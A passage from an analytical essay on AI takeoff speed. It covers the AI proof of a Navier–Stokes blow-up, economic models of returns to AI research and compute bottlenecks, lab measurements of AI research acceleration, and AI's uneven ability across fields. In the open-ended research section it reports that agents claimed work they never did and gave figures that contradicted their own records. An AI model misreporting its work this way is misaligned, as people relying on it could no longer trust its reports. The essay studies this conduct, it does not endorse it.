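Counting tokens instead of hours gives a much larger figure. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, a person would need almost 11,000 working years to think that much. By this measure, each agent thought about 25 times as fast as a person, so the group had the advantages of weakly superhuman AI in both speed and numbers. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. That is about $1,400 for each of those working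 years.

Success after so much work does not show that any agent thought better than a mathematician. The question dates back about 90 years, to work by the French mathematician Jean Leray in 1934. A hundred people working on it full time since then would have put in about 9,000 working years, close to the larger estimate for the agents.

The agents also ran on a better model, an internal system that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest named model at the time. OpenAI started the project partly because of a "step change" in that system's performance. Separating the effect of the better model from the effect of the amount of work would require giving the problem to 10,000 agents running an older model, or to one of the new agents for a hundred years without a break. OpenAI reported no such comparison.

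The company's work on a related problem is a reason to doubt that the number of agents was decisive. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can blow up without an outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years for one person, which a small team of mathematicians could easily match. If people had spent much more time than that on the problem without solving it, the agents must have been better at finding the right approach or known more of the relevant mathematics.

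### How new the ideas were

The Navier–Stokes proof used a plan that people had already devised. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), it relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for flows that might blow up, then proving that the simulation errors did not matter. Martínez-Zoroa instead worked out a method without computers in his 2021 dissertation under Córdoba.

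Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explained the method using a general equation N(u) = f, in which u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the laws of motion. One starts with a smooth flow u<sub>lo</sub> and adds a finer ripple u<sub>hi</sub>:

N(u<sub>lo</sub> + u<sub>hi</sub>) = f<sub>lo</sub> + f<sub>hi</sub>

The ripple should make the flow much wilder near the blow-up time while adding only a tiny correction, f<sub>hi</sub>, to the force. Repeating this with ever finer ripples produces, in the limit, a flow that blows up.

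The hard part is keeping the force smooth. A ripple with height a and frequency λ has a slope of about a × λ, its slope changes at a rate of about a × λ<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Suppose the nth correction to the force has frequency 10<sup>n</sup> and height 10<sup>−2n</sup>. The heights and the slopes each add up to a small total. But every correction adds about 1 to the rate at which the slope changes, so that rate can grow without limit. For the force to be completely smooth, the heights have to shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a rough force.

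The agents' main contribution was therefore to get from a rough force to a smooth one for Navier–Stokes. In a post written the night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said this was likely to work, and called it "widely expected" that mathematicians could make the equations blow up with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

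This looks more like weak superhumanity at scale than a better kind of mind. People had found the approach and experts expected it to succeed, but a great deal of difficult work remained. The method's inventors had not managed it, so it was not routine. But two people working full time from 2023 to 2026 would have put in about six working years, far less than even the lower estimate for the agents. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that the last step was beyond human-quality minds.

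Vinge's test for the sped-up dog was whether it would gain insight, and a checked proof can settle a question without giving anyone much insight. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He sees solving such problems as only a proxy for understanding mathematics better. But a proof that is hard to read may still contain a good idea that the AI has explained badly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof from a related project the most horrendous he had ever read, yet it was correct, and he and a colleague then spent weeks rewriting it so that people could follow it.

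### The dispute over credit

There is also a dispute about how much OpenAI's agents found for themselves in that project. Buckmaster, of New York University, had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. With help from several companies' models, they extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and by 15 August had made the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI began its own project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. It later realised that the rumours were related to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

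Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. He had also been putting drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, and said the company didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on them. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, though Bubeck said its Euler proof used an entirely different method.

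OpenAI wrote that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It added that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

The agents could have found the approach without a leak. The official problem includes versions with a smooth outside force, OpenAI assigned those versions to some of the groups, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic method. But Buckmaster said that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing it. The basic strategy came from people in either case, and the agents' share of the new ideas would be smaller if the model did learn from his drafts.

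In September some mathematicians objected that OpenAI had solved an easier problem than the one they had in mind. Scientific American reported that many experts pictured the problem without an outside force, and that it was unclear whether the new method could work without one. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the force by a different route, again with heavy use of AI. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called this route "one of the expected paths". So AI helped to finish this proof, too, along a route that mathematicians had already identified.

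Another proof on Tao's list may be a better test. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers and related patterns. So far the proof exists only as an enormous piece of computer-checkable code. An early look suggested that it uses the full power of several advanced areas of modern number theory. In late November mathematicians were still trying to work out its strategy. Until they do, they can't tell whether the AI had an idea that people would not have had, or combined known ideas on a scale that no person had the time for.

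## How fast AI improves once it does AI research

How long AI stays weakly superhuman depends largely on how quickly it improves once it does AI research itself. Better AI speeds up the research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument and the 2025 AI Futures Model both depend on which effect is larger. Economists who study innovation compare the two effects with a single number.

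### Returns to research

That number is the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given set of chips. Cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

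Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the chips do twice as much research a day. But efficiency doubles only when total research has grown by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>(1/r) − 1</sup>

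Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1, the same time when r is 1, and more time when r is below 1. The last column of the table uses 4.5 months for the first doubling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the recent pace of gains in training efficiency from software alone.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for all doublings | Time for ten doublings if the first takes 4.5 months |
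|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 times the first | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 times the first | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | No limit | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | No limit | 384 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, enough to make an AI that thinks at human speed as fast as Bostrom's upload. The ten doublings take 15 months if r is 2, but if r is 0.5, the tenth alone takes 192 years.

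Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, requires an infinite r. Any finite r takes into account Hanson's objection that engineers make the easiest improvements first.

The first doubling after full automation would probably take much less than 4.5 months, since AI would add so much labour at once. A shorter first doubling shortens every time in the last column by the same factor. It also lets progress surge for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.5 and automation makes the first doubling eight times faster. The first three doublings then take about four months in total, instead of 13.5 at the old pace. The fourth takes 4.5 months, as before automation, and the fifth takes nine. The surge makes software eight times as efficient, but progress then keeps slowing unless the company buys more chips.

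### More copies, faster copies and better ones

The formula assumes that doubling the labour doubles the research. Twice as many researchers usually do less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists allow for this with an exponent, λ. Four times as many researchers do 4<sup>λ</sup> times as much useful research, which is only twice as much if λ is 0.5.

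Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If AI that matched expert researchers needed no more computing power to run than current AI, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Adding them to a staff of 4,000 would increase research labour about 5,000-fold. With λ at 0.5, useful research would grow only about 71-fold.

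For a given r, the ratio between one doubling and the next becomes:

2<sup>λ((1/r) − 1)</sup>

With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, and all the doublings together take 6.3 times as long as the first instead of 3.4. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, because economists estimate r from periods when the number of researchers was growing, so the measured value already includes the effect of duplicated work.

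A company could avoid much of that duplication by running its AI faster instead of running more copies. Suppose r is 0.8 and λ is 0.5. Progress slows down if the company uses every efficiency gain to run more copies. If it uses the gains for speed instead, λ effectively becomes 1 and r becomes 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so progress accelerates. On these assumptions, a weakly superhuman mind in Vinge's original sense could set off an intelligence explosion that many ordinary minds could not, as long as its experiments sped up too.

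More efficient software can also improve AI, and Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways it does so. Running a finished AI more efficiently (inference) lets a company have more or faster copies of it. More efficient training lets the company build a more capable AI on the same chips. The first leads to weak superhumanity and the second could lead to strong superhumanity, but nobody knows how many extra copies would match a given improvement in ability. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and the usual calculation treats each gain as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. This may understate the effect of better minds, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

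*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the effects of efficiency and capability separately. In the model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and people still have to do some of them. Greater efficiency increases how much AI research a chip can do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the extreme case where no task can replace another, the limits are the same as in Amdahl's law, so reducing people's share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. More copies of the same AI would not raise this maximum, because they could not do the tasks that the original cannot do.

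Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can last three months or more. With r at 2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the third doubling takes just over two months, so a company that had to finish a new run for each doubling would fall behind the formula by the third. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that more efficient algorithms could gradually shorten the runs. A company can also improve an AI after its main training without starting again, though nobody knows how much either method can help.

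### Estimates of r and of the total speed-up

Eth and Davidson wrote their paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They thought the limited evidence leaned towards an r above 1, which would mean software progress could accelerate even without more chips.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how far the acceleration would go. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the time AI takes over the research, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. They gave roughly a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from more chips as well as better software. A company in the middle of their range would therefore progress very fast,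 but much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI does more than a century's work in about a year.

The result also depends on how much more software can improve. Whatever r is at first, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. If software could become only a hundred times more efficient, the acceleration would stop before the seventh doubling. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the answers. Davidson later agreed with critics that the uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make extremely large explosions more likely. The limit could also be lower than they assumed.

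A separate analysis by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval rules out a slowdown, which happens when r is below 1. Each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before if r were 0.38, and about 0.6 times as long if r were 3.21.

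Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else held research up. But the averages imply a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as much useful research. That seems unlikely for a large workforce. With the same r of about 1.39, a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. All three times would be shorter if the calculation included the sudden gain in labour instead of starting with a doubling at today's pace.

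The historical data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they left out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas, and its workforce grew at a different rate, their r would be wrong. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements that developers make after an AI's main training, so the true value could be higher.

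### Whether labour can replace chips

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has millions of AI researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. Davidson's 2023 assumption about research bottlenecks corresponds to a σ of about 0.67.

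According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether research gets harder more slowly than the AI workforce grows. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which they thought fairly implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how each company's mix of staff and chips changed as prices changed. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power quite easily. Their second gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace computing power at all.

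The models give different results because they use different measures of computing power. The first uses all the computing power available for research. Chips became much cheaper compared with researchers, and companies responded by using far more chips per employee, so the two look easy to substitute for each other. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI. Those AIs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive compared with a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that researchers were a poor substitute for them.

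The data are not enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's results would be the same with a different constant ratio, but they could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

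Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large AI. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one large test. Whitfill and Wu argue that this gives only a fixed advantage. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Researchers already extrapolate from small tests in some cases, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations.

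Eth and Davidson's reply about efficiency depends on the same point. Better algorithms let the company repeat last year's experiments with less compute, but the company can also use them to train a more advanced AI on its existing chips. Researchers can run many more tests than before if last year's experiments are still informative, but no more if they have to test ideas at the new level.

The growth of computing power may also have raised the estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest AIs but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements are useful only at large scale, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might have made less progress. But researchers may have looked for such improvements because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing,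 they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies run an experiment in which they give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and see which teams make more progress. Using AI labour would make this cheaper than hiring people. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Their answers would still be guesses, but about work they know first-hand.

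### What AI companies measured in 2026

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

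In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between types of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

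Google DeepMind measured its overall rate of progress and found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

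In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the phrase to mean AI that helps build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Anthropic reported a larger change in how much of the work AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would mean that a year's progress at the old pace took about seven months. The AI Futures Project used this estimate in November. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment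 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

Other studies measure all software progress, whether people or AI produced it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, which is where the 4.5-month doubling time comes from. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from about threefold a year for the main phase of training to tenfold for the whole process. Those rates imply doubling times of about seven and a half and three and a half months, so switching from one to the other would by itself double or halve the forecast length of a takeoff.

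In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. He said most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

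### How the measurements fit together

These results are compatible because they measure different parts of the process. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to AI. It leaves out the tasks they kept for themselves and the time they spent choosing tasks and checking results. Even if AI instantly finished half of all research work, research as a whole would go at most twice as fast, according to Amdahl's formula. An agent that monitors a training run successfully also may not make the run any faster.

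Google DeepMind's index measures results, so its steady trend doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. If r is 1, research effort must grow sixfold a year to keep efficiency growing sixfold a year. Leading AI companies have roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, and more chips and AI labour could have made up the difference. AI would then be a major cause of the gains even though their pace stayed the same. That would reconcile Kavukcuoglu's remark with the October report, although the situation may also have changed in the weeks between them, and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement.

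Kaplan's two statements support opposite sides of the dispute about computing power. If better algorithms produced most of the recent gains, a company can improve its AI a great deal without a much larger training run. But people discovered those algorithms by running experiments on a rapidly growing supply of chips. Measuring how much the algorithms contributed to past gains can't show how many of them people would have discovered with a fixed supply of chips.

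The yearly efficiency figures measure how fast software improves, while r measures how that rate changes as research effort grows. A sixfold yearly gain could come from an r of 0.8 if research effort grew very quickly, or from an r of 2 if it grew slowly. Similarly, a company whose research has become 1.7 times as fast will not necessarily keep speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and in their data doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that the return to research is about 1. Under that assumption, progress speeds up without more people or chips only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by at least roughly 15%.

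They then looked at Anthropic, whose best available score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is accurate and AI was no help in February 2025, productivity grew by only about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Growth of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

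By this estimate, AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But they also think each point now adds more than it used to. AI that can write a whole program helps researchers far more than AI that can complete a sentence, so an average over 16 points may be well below the effect of the latest point. The 15% threshold is also rough, because it would double if the return to research were 0.5 and halve if it were 2.

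### Current expectations

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median probability of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. This is a different question, since an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

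Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. That progress is good evidence that AI can do difficult work when a computer can check the answers, but weaker evidence about research that needs slow or expensive experiments.

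Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

Patel and Erdil were forecasting different events, but the uncertainty about r could produce a gap of several years by itself. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 2.4 years when r is 1.2 and 9.2 years when r is 0.8. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r include both values.

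## Whether AI passes human level in every field at once

Patel's forecast has one date for AI that matches the best AI researchers and another for AI that matches the best experts in every field. Early writers on takeoff mostly needed only one date, because they pictured a single mind passing a single human level.

Both of the old terms assume that AI passes human level in every field at once, since a weakly superhuman mind has the whole human range and a superintelligence has to lead in practically every field. An AI far above people in mathematics and below them elsewhere is neither. Bostrom excluded even companies and the scientific community from superintelligence. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

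Hall thought early on that it was misleading to call an AI "human-equivalent", since AI was already beyond the human scale at chess but had not yet reached it in reading and writing. Reading and writing have since become two of AI's strengths, so a weakness at one time is poor evidence that it will last. Hall also expected AI to have little effect on the human condition while crossing the human range, except perhaps on the economy if the crossing took a very long time.

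If AI reaches human level in different fields at different times, the weakly superhuman stage may never happen, even in a slow takeoff. Suppose AI matches the best people in mathematics in year 0, in diagnosis in year 1, in open-ended research in year 3 and in surgery in year 7, and that it takes two more years to get far beyond them in each field. By the time it matches the best surgeons, it has been far beyond the best mathematicians for five years, so it never has the whole human range at merely human quality. The takeoff lasts nine years if counted from when AI matches people in the first field, and two if counted from when it matches them in the last.

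### Mathematics

The fastest measured rise is on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI can reason at length and run programs before it submits an answer, and a computer checks the answer.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.25% on the day the benchmark was announced in July 2025, according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give two scores from the following months. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

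| Model | Score | Equivalent number of unpublished problems |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.25% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last score is not exactly comparable with the others. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so earlier models may have lost points on faulty questions. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 earlier problems and their solutions, but that access can't explain the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and only 25% of those it had. A model that misses one problem in the whole set must also have solved nearly all the unseen ones.

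Scores on open problems are much lower. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

This doesn't put AI below human level, because people had solved none of the 68 problems. Settling two of them for at most a few hundred dollars each would be a remarkable result for a mathematician. The budget also matters a lot. At OpenAI's estimated price of $15 million, the Navier–Stokes effort cost 50,000 times as much as one attempt here. A score near 100% on problems that experts have already solved therefore doesn't show how far above the experts an AI is.

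### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft published its study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, using 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a separate set of emergency cases. Park (2026), in *"Better Than a Doctor"*, a Korean news report, gives the results:

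| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult | 83% | 22% | 36% |
| Emergency | 80% | – | – |

On the emergency cases, doctors were right 47% of the time.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized an earlier version of the study for comparing the system with only 21 generalists and restricting their access to textbooks and colleagues. The new figures partly address this criticism. Textbooks and internet searches raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap.

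The doctors still worked alone, though hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The study therefore compares a panel of AI agents with individual generalists, and some of the panel's advantage could come from having several agents. However, Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

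Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the experiments used the records of real emergency patients. So AI is probably better than most generalists at diagnosing from a record, but nobody has shown that it beats the best specialists, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

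### Open-ended research

AI does much worse when it has to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

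The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But they rejected these hypotheses after small, weak tests and then reported the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

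Both agents lacked the judgement to see that the question was still unanswered. More speed would not have helped much, because both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but both models were older than the best ones of late 2026.

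A larger test did include newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions for success. Nine AI agents then attempted each follow-up, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. Lee and colleagues counted 114 as failing on integrity, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

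A paper had to pass every item on its checklist. If it had a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent items, it would have only a 13% chance of passing them all. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out papers that get most things right. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own, which could have biased the grading in its favour, but it failed all its own papers too.

Two tests focus on inventing methods for AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models also fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges, for which they had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures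 of success.

Lee and colleagues deliberately chose research problems that an agent could pursue in code alone, and the longest of the runs with a stated limit lasted six days. The results therefore don't show how AI would handle a year of laboratory work, which also involves equipment, materials and slow experiments.

### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly at these. Kapoor and colleagues think such tests are a poor guide to whether AI can automate research as a whole. Their main evidence is the experiment with the two unpublished papers, which all three helped conduct.

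Such a gap could plausibly arise because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer. Each round of training may therefore improve an AI's mathematics and coding more than its judgement about what to study.

The evidence that the gap is large is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Measuring growth would require giving successive generations of models the same open-ended test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on six of its 15 papers and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. That suggests improvement in at least one part of open-ended work, unless the judge favoured its own papers. On these particular tests, any further change can only narrow the gap, because one score is close to 100% and another is zero.

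The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that an AI that is good at only some things may still be able to help build one that is good at everything. AI could first become very good at the measurable parts of AI research, such as making training more efficient. The models it helps build might then acquire the missing abilities, either because research skills transfer to other fields, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, or because researchers find ways to train those abilities.

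This reply depends on how much of AI research is measurable. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how heavily progress at the leading companies relies on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined objectives. Suppose a fifth of the work is open-ended and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Progress becomes about eight times as fast if the measurable work produces useful gains on its own, but only 3.6 times as fast if every gain also needs its share of open-ended work.

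The result Owen and Bye describe is a problem for the reply, because the benefit of a better training method can be measured, yet the agents failed to find one as good as the human method. A clear target makes it possible to recognise a good idea, but someone still has to think of it. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents are also uneven within AI research, succeeding far more often at monitoring training runs than at complex coding.

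Developers may be able to make some open-ended tasks checkable. In the experiment with the two papers, AI reviewers that the agents set up never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. If AI is better at judging research than doing it, developers could use its judgements as rewards in training. But since both papers were bad, the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

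The reply is therefore fairly strong for open-ended work that AI can do and check on a computer. It is weaker for fields where checking results is slow, unless AI can learn to predict them from something faster. Tadepalli's point about collecting data outside AI still applies to those fields.

### Measuring breadth

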